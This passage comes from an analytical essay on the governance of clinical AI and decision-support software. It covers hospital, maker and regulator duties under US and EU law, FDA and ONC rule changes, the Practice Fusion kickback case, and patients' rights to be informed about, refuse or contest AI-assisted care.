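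However, SB 503 deals only with bias. It does not require a hospital to check, for example, whether a sepsis model misses half the cases in every group. A California Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft describes amendments that would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final act does not require audits and sets no penalty of its own. A hospital that complies can still lose a discrimination case, because compliance is no defence under the act.

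A hospital can also become a developer under the act if it "substantially modifies" a system for commercial or public use. Raising the alert threshold on one ward probably would not count, but retraining the model and offering it to other hospitals probably would. A hospital that builds a system only for itself does not have to write the developer's documentation if it has equivalent information readily available.

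A federal rule already addresses some of the same issues. Section 92.210 of the health department's civil rights regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), bars health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule applies to any provider paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The rule also covers tools that do not use AI or a computer, such as paper scoring charts.

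Since 1 May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The duties would cover a sepsis model that uses the patient's age, even if it ignored race. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in a letter that the rule does not prescribe how a provider looks for the risk. A large hospital might commission a statistical test, while a small clinic might ask the tool's maker for its test results.

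The California Hospital Association argued, about an earlier version of SB 503, that federal law already required hospitals to identify such tools and reduce the risk. The complaint about duplication was fair, but the final act covers more systems. For example, a model might use none of the listed characteristics as inputs but work less well for Black patients because it learned from hospitals with few of them. SB 503 would cover that model if the hospital could reasonably have foreseen the problem. The federal duty to identify tools would not, although the general ban on discrimination might.

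Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that dealt with gender identity, but Section 92.210 was not among them. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions still apply.

In July 2026, HHS removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law covering race, colour and national origin. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), from LeadingAge, an association of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. Section 92.210 belongs to a different set of regulations, so hospitals should still look for biased tools. But the department now says it will concentrate its Title VI enforcement on intentional discrimination, and it may be slow to pursue a hospital over an unintended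 racial difference.

### Duties in the European Union and England

Once it applies, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will give hospitals broader duties, covering accuracy and safety as well as bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, a hospital must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, monitor how it works, manage its input data and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system presents a risk, the hospital must inform the maker and the authorities. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), adds that the hospital must suspend the system.

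A hospital cannot do all this through individual clinicians. Somebody has to store the logs, notice when the model starts missing cases and have the authority to turn it off. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources for human oversight. The hospital could give the work to a committee, a chief medical officer or the head of intensive care.

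The maker limits that freedom by writing the instructions. If the instructions allow a range of thresholds, the hospital may choose any threshold within it but would risk breaching Article 26 by going outside it. If they specify one threshold, the hospital's main choices are who receives the alerts and whether to use the system.

England divides the safety work between two National Health Service standards. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Each side needs a clinician responsible for safety and a log of the hazards it has found. For a sepsis model, the maker might record that the score is unreliable when a blood result is missing. The hospital would then have to ask how often its own results are late and who will watch those patients, which the maker cannot answer because it does not run the laboratory.

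### The Joint Commission's certificate

American hospitals can also ask an outside body to review how they govern AI. The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, explains that the guidance is not binding. It covers governance, privacy, data security, the reporting of safety events, and the assessment of risk and bias.

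In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification programme that builds on the guidance. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) describes it as voluntary. CHAI released governance playbooks at about the same time. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), these cover oversight committees, assessing risks, managing systems throughout their use, and supervising outside suppliers.

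The firm also notes that the programme assesses organisations and does not certify individual AI products. A certificate can therefore show that a hospital has a process for checking its sepsis model, but not that the model works. The certificate's value to a patient depends largely on how demanding that process is. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* reports that the 2025 guidance let each organisation interpret local validation and monitoring flexibly. One hospital might run a model silently for three months, while another might read the maker's test results and decide they were good enough.

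### Cost and throughput

Critics doubt that a hospital will always use its authority to benefit patients. Managers may want to discharge patients sooner or employ fewer nurses, and a committee that reports to them may choose settings that help them do so. Modi writes that hospitals often justify AI purchases by expected savings and faster patient flow. She argues that the interests of managers and clinicians will diverge if the gains go to the hospital while staff get extra alerts to check.

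The hospital's control over the settings can also weaken the clinician's right to override. Modi describes organisations that track override rates and ask clinicians for more explanation when they reject a recommendation than when they accept one. Clinicians may then follow the system to protect themselves, and the hospital will no longer be able to tell from its override data which alerts are bad.

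Defenders of hospital authority can reply that staff time is a legitimate consideration, because a nurse who spends an hour on false alarms has an hour less for other patients. The objection is stronger when the hospital created the staff shortage. If managers cut the number of nurses and the committee then raises the alert threshold because nobody has time to answer alerts, the committee's decision is sensible, but the hospital should not have caused the problem.

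Hospitals could make such decisions easier to challenge by writing down the trade-off. A committee that chose the high threshold should state why it considers ten false alarms worse than one more missed case, and whether its answer would change if the ward had another nurse. Staff could then dispute the reasoning, and a later committee could check whether the nursing shortage still existed.

The joint committee in the US Senate bill could only advise management. A hospital could go further and require the votes of the nurses and physicians who receive an alert before changing the alert's threshold. These clinicians may favour their own convenience over patients' safety, so they should not be able to decide alone either. Modi suggests that hospitals monitor alert burden and fatigue alongside accuracy, make overrides easy, and spend some of the savings on staffing. These suggestions are reasonable,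 but managers who bought the system to reduce staffing costs have little reason to adopt the last one voluntarily.

### Hospitals without the staff or the patients

A small hospital may have nobody who can do the analyst's job. SB 503 still applies to clinics and even to physicians practising alone, and it requires them to regularly monitor any system with a foreseeable risk of bias. The words "reasonable and proportionate" presumably allow a solo physician to take simpler steps than a university hospital. But she uses the same model on her patients, and a less thorough check is more likely to miss a fault that affects them.

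Hiring an analyst would not entirely solve the problem, because a small hospital also has too few cases to measure the model's performance precisely. Suppose it sees 70 patients with sepsis in a year and the model catches 56 of them, or 80%. The model's true rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 88% (a 95% confidence interval). If only ten of the patients belong to one ethnic group and the model catches eight, the interval for them runs from about 49% to 94%. The hospital could not tell whether the model works well for these patients or misses half their cases. A hospital group with 700 cases and the same 80% result would have an overall interval of about 77% to 83%.

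Small hospitals can get a larger sample by pooling their results. Ten hospitals with 70 cases each would have the same 700 cases as the group, and they could share one analyst. But the average might hide a hospital where the model works badly, perhaps because its blood results arrive late. Each hospital would still need to look for local problems, such as missing inputs or a sudden change in the number of alerts. It can often detect these without many sepsis cases.

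Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, says its guidance is meant for health systems of all sizes and with different resources, according to HIT Consultant (2025). Flexible guidance is more useful to a rural hospital than a standard it cannot meet, but the flexibility could also become an excuse to use a system nobody there has tested. A hospital that can neither test a model nor join others that have tested it should consider leaving the model off, especially if its staff already check patients for sepsis by hand.

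Hospitals may also have less information about the systems they buy. ONC had required makers of certified record software to support access to "source attributes", facts about how a decision-support tool was developed and tested. *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a final rule published on 28 October 2026 removed that requirement, along with one for managing the tools' risks. ONC did so partly because developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

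A nurse answering an alert has no time to read about training data, but that is a weak reason for withholding the information from hospitals, because the analyst who tests the model before any nurse sees it needs to know. Californian hospitals can demand documentation under SB 503 for systems with a foreseeable risk of bias. Elsewhere, a hospital may have to insist on documentation in the contract. A large hospital group can threaten to buy from someone else, but a small hospital whose record system comes from the model's maker will usually have to accept what that company offers.

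## The view that the maker controls the settings under regulation

Some people think every hospital should run a system as its maker tested it, or at least within limits the maker has tested, while a regulator checks the maker. Clinicians could still override individual alerts. A small hospital that has to use its sepsis model exactly as supplied has less choice than a large one, but it may also make fewer mistakes. Device law in the United States and the European Union largely follows this approach, although much American decision-support software isn't covered by that law.

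### The case for the maker

A test result describes one configuration. If a maker reports that its sepsis model catches 80% of cases, that figure was measured with a particular version, threshold and set of inputs, on a particular group of patients. A hospital that raises the threshold expects to catch fewer cases, but other changes can do harm that nobody expects. For example, a hospital might suppress alerts for patients already receiving antibiotics, to reduce interruptions for its nurses. Surgeons often give antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, so the change would also silence the alert for some surgical patients who go on to develop sepsis.

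Changes also interact. A product with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, and no maker will test them all. If 200 hospitals each choose their own, most will probably be running a combination that nobody has tested.

The maker is also the only party that can see a fault across all its customers. Suppose the model misses sepsis in patients who take a heart drug that slows the pulse, affecting one admission in 5,000. A hospital with 12,000 admissions a year would see two or three cases annually and might attribute each to bad luck, while 200 such hospitals would see about 480. The maker can find the pattern if hospitals report their missed cases and run the same configuration. If they have all altered the model, the maker will struggle to distinguish a fault in the product from the effect of a local change.

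This is a good argument against careless changes, but it doesn't show that the maker's default suits every hospital. The maker tested the model on patients elsewhere, and keeping the default doesn't make those results apply to a hospital where sepsis is rarer. If makers want hospitals to use only tested settings, they should test several thresholds and publish the results so that hospitals can choose among them.

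### Which software FDA regulates

Software that meets all four criteria in the 2016 exemption is not a medical device under American law. The law firm Covington sets out the criteria, and the table shows how they apply to a drug-interaction checker and a sepsis alert.

| To be exempt, the software must | Drug-interaction checker | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment | Passes | Probably passes if it uses readings taken at intervals, but not if it analyses a continuous stream |
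| Display, analyse or print medical information | Passes | Passes |
| Support a health professional or give recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Passes | Doubtful, because it scores the risk of one condition |
| Let the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Passes if it shows its source | Probably fails, because staff must respond quickly |

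Software that fails any one of them is a device, and its maker may need FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

The fourth criterion relies on the clinician to check the software's output, which reduces the need for FDA to examine the software first. If a physician can see that a warning about warfarin is based on a published interaction, she can look it up and decide whether it matters for her patient. If she sees only a sepsis score of 71, she cannot retrace the calculation and must either trust the number or ignore it. The exemption therefore assumes that the clinician has enough information and time to disagree with the software.

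However, the criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let physicians do. A product can meet it even if busy physicians never open the explanation, in which case neither FDA nor the physician has checked the advice.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment. The most noticeable change is to the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Under the old guidance, a program that named one drug was a device even when only one drug suited the patient, so, as Covington points out, developers seemed to need a list of options for every case. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has not explained how a developer should decide that only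 one option is appropriate.

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the result. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, describes such software as potentially "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, conclude that it still fails the third criterion and that FDA has chosen not to regulate it. Their reading fits the wording better, since an agency does not need enforcement discretion for software the law already exempts. The difference could matter later because FDA can withdraw a non-enforcement policy without a change in the law by Congress.

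FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. In 2022 it said that any score for a specific disease was grounds for regulation. The new guidance drops that statement and gives examples of scores that do not need FDA's review. One predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say how far in the future the predicted event must be for the software to avoid review.

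FDA's treatment of urgent decisions changed less than it might appear. FDA moved most of its discussion of them from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once cannot review the basis of the advice. It also moved its discussion of automation bias there. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. One old article is weak support for a rule that covers so many products. But FDA's point about time hardly depends on the article, because a nurse who has five minutes to respond to a sepsis alert cannot spend ten checking how the model reached its score.

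The guidance does not mention AI, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Covington says the omission leaves makers of clinical chatbots uncertain about how to meet the criteria. A tool like the Kenyan clinics' AI Consult would raise several difficulties in the United States. FDA wants recommendations to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, but a language model draws on a huge mix of text. It can also give reasons for its advice that may not reflect how it arrived at that advice.

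### What this leaves to hospitals

If software is exempt, or FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for it, the agency reviews neither the product nor later changes to it. The maker still controls the defaults, but without the review that was supposed to justify that control. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A hospital may be the first organization other than the maker to test such a score.

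A hospital still needs to validate a regulated device locally, but it can rely on FDA having examined the maker's evidence. One record system may contain both regulated and exempt functions that look much the same on screen, so a hospital should ask the maker to identify in writing which functions are regulated.

A hospital can also bring unregulated software under FDA regulation by changing it. If its analysts adapt an unregulated heart-risk score to predict which inpatients will have a heart attack by the next morning, they turn a long-range estimate into the sort of urgent prediction that FDA regulates. Connecting the score to a continuous heart monitor could also make it subject to regulation, under the first criterion.

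### Changes that FDA approves in advance

The maker of a cleared device ordinarily has to file a new submission before changing it significantly, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. That requirement is reasonable for a hip implant but slow for a model that the maker wants to retrain every year. FDA therefore lets makers seek authorisation for some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr explains that, once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each.

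In August 2025, FDA issued its current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under this guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, reports that a December 2024 version had already widened the guidance from machine learning to AI in general.

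Suppose the maker of a sepsis model plans to retrain it every year on new admissions, keeping the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis. It promises to test each new version on 20,000 past admissions from ten hospitals whose data it did not use for training. It will release a version only if it catches at least 80% of cases overall and at least 75% in every ethnic group, and raises no more than 372 false alarms per 1,000 admissions.

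The plan must also address what could go wrong. Some patients in the new data will have recovered quickly because an alert led to early treatment. A retrained model might rate similar patients as low risk, much as the pneumonia model did with asthmatics. The maker could have physicians review a sample of treated patients before it uses those patients' records for retraining.

If next year's version catches 83% of cases overall but only 70% in one ethnic group, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker also could not use the plan to add nurses' notes as an input or extend the model to children, because FDA never reviewed those changes. It would normally have to go back to the agency for them.

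A plan can also allow the device to vary between sites. The maker could test a range of thresholds and specify how each hospital should check the one it chooses. This would address much of the complaint that central control ignores local conditions. But hospitals cannot write the plan themselves, and a maker has little reason to include local options that its customers haven't demanded. Patients also depend on the maker to run its tests honestly, since FDA does not review each new version before release.

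### When a hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties

American device regulations use the term "remanufacturer" for anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. A remanufacturer takes on duties that normally belong to the manufacturer, which can include seeking FDA clearance for the altered device. A hospital that picks a threshold from a range in the maker's instructions is not a remanufacturer, because the maker designed the device to work that way. If the hospital retrains the model on its own patients' data and gets quite different scores, it probably is one.

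The boundary is less clear for changes that do not alter the model itself. For example, a hospital might hold back sepsis alerts for half an hour after physiotherapy, which affects when staff see the score but not the score itself. If the hospital does this in its own messaging system, it can argue that it has only decided how to deliver the device's output, but that argument is weaker if it rewrites the device's alert rule.

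Physicians have more freedom than these rules suggest. American law generally lets them use a legally sold device on a patient for a purpose outside its label, so a physician might consult an adult sepsis score for a sixteen-year-old. The regulations also exempt licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA when they alter devices solely for their own practice. The exemption names physicians, dentists and optometrists but not hospitals, so a hospital that altered a model for several hundred physicians could not safely assume it was exempt.

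The European Union has no general exemption like the American one. Its Medical Device Regulation treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a device that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 16 transfers a manufacturer's obligations to anyone who changes a device's intended purpose or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance. A hospital that retrained a sepsis model could need its own technical file, an outside assessment and a system for reporting serious incidents.

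Article 25 of the EU AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems. A hospital becomes the provider, the Act's word for the maker, if it puts its own name on such a system or substantially modifies it. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the purpose the maker assessed. A hospital also becomes the provider if it gives a lower-risk system a high-risk purpose, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency. It would then have the same duties as a company selling triage software.

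| Change by the hospital | US device rules | EU device rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a threshold within the maker's range | No new duties | No new duties | No new duties |
| Retrains the model | Manufacturer's duties if performance changes significantly | Manufacturer's duties if compliance may be affected | Provider's duties if the maker had not planned for it and it affects compliance |
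| Gives the system a new purpose | Manufacturer's duties are possible if the hospital alters the device; a physician may use it outside its label | Manufacturer's duties | Provider's duties if the system is high-risk for that purpose |

The European device rule is stricter than the other EU law in one respect, because it applies even to a modification that only "may" affect compliance. But the same regulation lets hospitals make and modify devices for their own patients under lighter duties. The hospital needs a suitable quality system, may not pass the device to another organisation, and must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. A university hospital might be able to justify this for children with a rare disease, but would find it harder for ordinary adult sepsis, which several companies' products already cover.

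Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the original maker stops being the provider of the system the hospital has changed, but it normally has to cooperate by supplying information and technical access. It does not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The device rule already applies, but the EU has postponed Article 25, among other duties. Neither provision settles who compensates a patient harmed after a change.

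These rules discourage reckless changes, but they can also keep a bad setting in place. A hospital that has found a harmless way to remove 60 false alarms a month may not use it because its lawyers fear the hospital would take on a manufacturer's duties. The hospital can ask the maker to add the option, but a maker with 200 customers may be slow to act on one customer's request. Regulators could help by requiring makers to answer such requests within a fixed time and explain any refusal.

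### The federal rule on showing sources

The facts known as source attributes could help a hospital judge which changes are safe, but ONC will stop requiring them on 28 December 2026. Certification is voluntary for software companies, although hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in Medicare payments.

The earlier text, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), required software to be able to show 13 facts about decision support based on published evidence and 31 about predictive models. The facts about models included their intended patients, known risks, training data, results in outside tests and update schedule. A record-system company that supplied the model itself had to describe these facts in plain language, though for some, such as outside testing, it could state that no information was available.

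Designated users at the hospital could edit these descriptions. If the maker listed a catch rate of 80% and the hospital's analyst found 65% in local patients, she could add her result for colleagues to read. Her edit did not change the model or its threshold. The part of the rule that lets designated users activate and configure decision support is not among the provisions ONC removed, according to the National Law Review. The hospital therefore keeps some certified control over what runs but is no longer guaranteed a description of it.

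ONC reversed its position within about a year. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), it encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, it proposed removing these attributes, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rule as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list of attributes to a nutrition label. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software companies, was pleased that the final rule adopted several of its recommendations, but it did not single out this one.

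Developers told ONC that clinicians seldom read such material. If so, FDA's exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations also looks doubtful. The two kinds of information differ, since a physician can check a warning against a guideline without knowing who was in the training data. But regulators should not assume that clinicians will read an explanation just because it is available.

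Developers may keep displaying the information voluntarily, and some customers will insist on it, but others may have to pay for it. Commenters warned ONC that functions it no longer required could return as premium features, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and might now see what each one costs. It expects developers to spend their savings on new technology rather than on lower prices. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

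### Secrecy, updates and borrowed models

Critics of maker control object that hospitals cannot judge a product whose workings are secret. FDA's new guidance lets makers keep more secret, because the agency accepts a summary of the general approach behind a recommendation, at a level of detail suited to the user. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with proprietary algorithms to welcome this. Makers can fairly reply that publishing a model's source code might greatly help competitors without helping nurses at all, and that a hospital can test a model on its own patients without knowing the formula.

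That reply works best for regulated devices, where the FDA can examine confidential material on the public's behalf. If the product is exempt, no regulator has checked the confidential material behind the summary. Makers of exempt software should therefore disclose more to their customers than makers of cleared devices, but current rules give them little reason to do so.

Updates can also make a hospital's testing out of date. Suppose a hospital spends three months testing a sepsis model and sets the alert threshold at 60. The maker then releases a version that gives most patients slightly higher scores. At the same threshold, the wards now receive far more alerts, and the hospital's test results apply to a version it no longer runs. If nobody announced the update, staff may spend days looking for a fault in their own laboratory.

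The maker's defence is that waiting for permission can also harm patients. If it discovers that the model misses sepsis in patients on a common heart drug, it should not leave the fault in place at 200 hospitals until every hospital's committee has met. That justifies making urgent repairs without permission, but the maker should still tell hospitals about them. For routine updates, the maker could give a month's notice, supply test results for both versions and let hospitals keep using the old version while they run the new one silently. American law allows FDA to require that a change control plan include updated labelling and notice to users if the device does not work as intended after a change. For exempt software, the hospital has to obtain such terms in its contract, except where state laws such as SB 503 already require them.

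Control is even harder when the maker of a clinical tool depends on another company's language model, as Penda did. If the supplier changes or withdraws the model, the maker has to adapt a product that was tested with the old version. The new model may score better on medical exams but still mark too many harmless prescriptions red.

A careful maker can fix the model version in its contract, repeat its clinical tests before switching, and compare the old and new models' advice on a set of difficult past cases. A change control plan might cover the switch if the maker could describe the replacement and the tests in enough detail, but it may know little about a model that its supplier has not yet released. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The agreement helps the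 clinical maker learn what has changed, but it may not keep an old model available.

### Practice Fusion and commercial motive

Makers can also misuse their control for money. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied health-record software to physicians, admitted to soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid company. According to the Department of Justice's 2020 press release *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Both companies expected the alert to lead physicians to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion promoted it to the opioid company as a good return on investment.

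Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies. The company agreed to pay more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture under a deferred prosecution agreement. It also agreed to pay about $118.6 million in civil settlements, which covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements as well. The government alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts and the criteria for showing them, and had sometimes drafted the wording. No court decided those civil allegations. Physicians wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but the Justice Department does not say how many they would have written anyway.

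Physicians could override the pain alert, but this gave patients limited protection because a physician would have needed to know who had paid for the alert to recognise it as marketing. Rules about safety testing might not have helped either, because an alert can work as designed and still serve the wrong purpose.

Defenders of maker control can point out that hospitals have commercial motives too, and that a single company is easier to investigate than thousands of separate practices. Prosecutors did catch Practice Fusion, and the penalty was large, but they acted under an anti-kickback law after the alerts had influenced prescriptions for years. A maker whose own sales benefit from a default might need no outside payment, and so might never break that law.

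ONC's rule required certified software to be able to show the funding source, among other facts, but these requirements end in December 2026. Disclosure would not have been a complete safeguard, because a company taking illegal payments may lie about them. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained certification by concealing that its software failed other requirements. The company's agreement with prosecutors went further than disclosure and required an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could introduce it. That condition did not bind its competitors, but a hospital could write a similar one into its contracts and refuse any alert whose maker would not name the sponsor.

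## What patients may refuse, contest or set

A patient can refuse the treatment a system recommends, but by then the maker, the hospital and the clinician have usually settled everything else about the system. Some ethicists want patients to have a say earlier. They argue that a recommendation combines facts about what each treatment does with judgements about which results matter, and that patients should make those judgements because they will live with the results.

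### Value judgements in a recommendation

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments, favouring those that kept patients alive and free of disease longest. Many patients want that, but others would give up some of that time to avoid severe side effects. McDougall argued that if software makes the same choice for every patient and hides it, medicine may return to paternalism, in which the expert decides what is good for the patient.

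Suppose two men have the same cancer at the same stage, and a model makes the same predictions for both. The numbers are invented.

| Treatment | Expected months of life | Months with severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger chemotherapy | 30 | 12 |
| Milder chemotherapy | 24 | 3 |

The first man wants as much time as possible with his young daughter, and he values a month with severe side effects at about 80% of a good month. The stronger treatment therefore gives him the equivalent of 27.6 good months, and the milder one 23.4. The second man nursed his wife through chemotherapy and values such a month at only 10% of a good one. The stronger treatment gives him the equivalent of 19.2 good months and the milder one 21.3, so he should choose the milder one. Anyone who values a month with severe side effects at more than a third of a good month should prefer the stronger treatment. A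 ranking by survival puts the stronger treatment first for both men, which is wrong for the second, and better data about the cancer would not correct that error.

Defenders of such systems can reply that the software only gives advice. The second man and his physician can read the list, discuss it and choose the milder drug. McDougall thinks this discussion comes too late, because the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. She is right about rushed appointments, in which the physician may discuss only the top option. Her objection is weaker if the screen shows survival and side effects separately, without ranking the options.

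McDougall proposes "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by each patient's goals. A simple version could have patients answer questions about side effects before it listed treatments. Some patients will struggle to answer, and someone who learned yesterday that he has cancer may answer differently next week, so physicians would still have to talk through the decision with their patients.

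The patient has authority over how much a bad month is worth to him, but not over whether the prediction of 30 months is accurate. His claim is also weaker when one setting applies to many people. A patient might accept extra blood tests to reduce the risk that staff miss his sepsis, but lowering the alert threshold for the whole ward would take nurses away from other patients.

### Being told that AI was used

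Patients can refuse or contest a system only if they know about it. California has a disclosure rule, section 1339.75 of its Health and Safety Code, but it covers messages to patients, not clinical decisions. According to the text on AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the rule applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. The message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human being. Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) explains that the disclaimer goes at the top of an email and stays on screen throughout an online chat. The rule does not cover messages about appointments and bills, according to a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024).

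The rule also exempts any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. This section would therefore let a hospital use a model to help choose a patient's chemotherapy without telling the patient, as long as a physician wrote or checked its messages to the patient. Texas goes further with SB 1188, which since September 2025 has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

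An early draft of AB 2575, the California bill on retaliation that Newsom vetoed, would have given patients much more information. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis reproduces a clause that required a plain-language disclosure to any patient whose care a tool might affect, with a link in the patient's health record. The disclosure would have listed the tool's inputs, known biases, testing and funding source. If the clinic knew that a drug company had paid for an alert, as one did for Practice Fusion's, the patient could have learned it too. The committee's amendments of April 2026 removed the patient disclosure and also dropped the funding source from the information staff would receive.

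Opponents of the bill's disclosures had a reasonable objection to the patient notices, because a hospital that runs 30 tools would have to give some patients 30 documents. But the legislature could have required a short notice when a system materially influenced a diagnosis or treatment, with details available on request. Article 26 of the EU AI Act contains a roughly similar notice requirement. Hospitals will have to tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act makes or assists a decision about them, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027.

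### Refusing AI

Patients can usually refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of the software behind it. It is much less certain that they can refuse the software itself. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a study of AI in a clinical pathway, considers a British patient who does not want AI to analyse slides of her tissue. She may have no right to prevent this, because the law has traditionally left the processing of samples to professionals.

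In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. It does not protect a patient whose physician looks at a sepsis score and then decides independently, because that decision is not solely automated.

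The case is harder when a physician signs whatever appears on the screen. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital, although the case concerned loans.

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a broader right to have physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, though the physicians could still use equipment that contains AI. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they base this right mainly on the patient's standing as a citizen. A patient who fears that society is becoming too dependent on AI should be able to refuse its involvement, provided her fear is rational and she could defend it in public debate. Refusing also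 protects her from a biased or inaccurate system.

The proviso is a problem because a hospital would have to examine a patient's politics or religion before honouring her refusal. Basing the right on her autonomy would be simpler, since a patient who refuses surgery does not have to show that her reasons are rational.

Refusing AI may make a patient's care worse. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, one respondent compared patients who reject AI with opponents of vaccines. Many others thought that patients with the capacity to decide should be free to make unwise decisions. Some doubted that patients would keep this choice, because if software reads every scan, there may eventually be no radiologists who are still good at reading scans unaided.

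Patients can also have rational medical grounds for refusal. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) points out that patients from groups poorly represented in a large language model's (LLM's) data have reason to question its accuracy for them. A hospital that has never tested the model on such patients cannot honestly tell them that their doubts are mistaken.

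The more serious objection is practical, because one record system may use AI to summarise notes, check drugs, score risks and suggest treatments, and staff cannot remove all of it for one patient. Temsah and colleagues reply that a patient may ask staff not to use a tool on her, or she may ask the hospital to provide an equivalent service without it. They think the first request usually has the stronger moral claim, because the second uses staff and money that other patients need.

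A patient might ask a hospital both to hide her score from a sepsis model and to have her nurse check her by hand every hour instead. Hiding the score would be easy, but the hourly checks would leave the nurse less time for other patients. The hospital could reasonably offer her the ordinary checks and explain that nobody would receive an early warning from the model.

Temsah and colleagues advise clinicians to first ask what worries the patient. If she objects to an outside company receiving her notes, the clinician may be able to keep them out of one tool and still use the others. If she wants no AI anywhere in her care, the clinician should tell her which uses he cannot avoid rather than promise a complete opt-out that the hospital cannot deliver.

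### Contesting the output

A patient who contests an output wants it checked, but may still want to benefit from the system. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to challenge the data about them, possible bias, the system's accuracy, and how the work was divided between software and clinicians. They reason that people have a right to protect themselves against harm, discrimination and invasions of privacy, and cannot do so without information.

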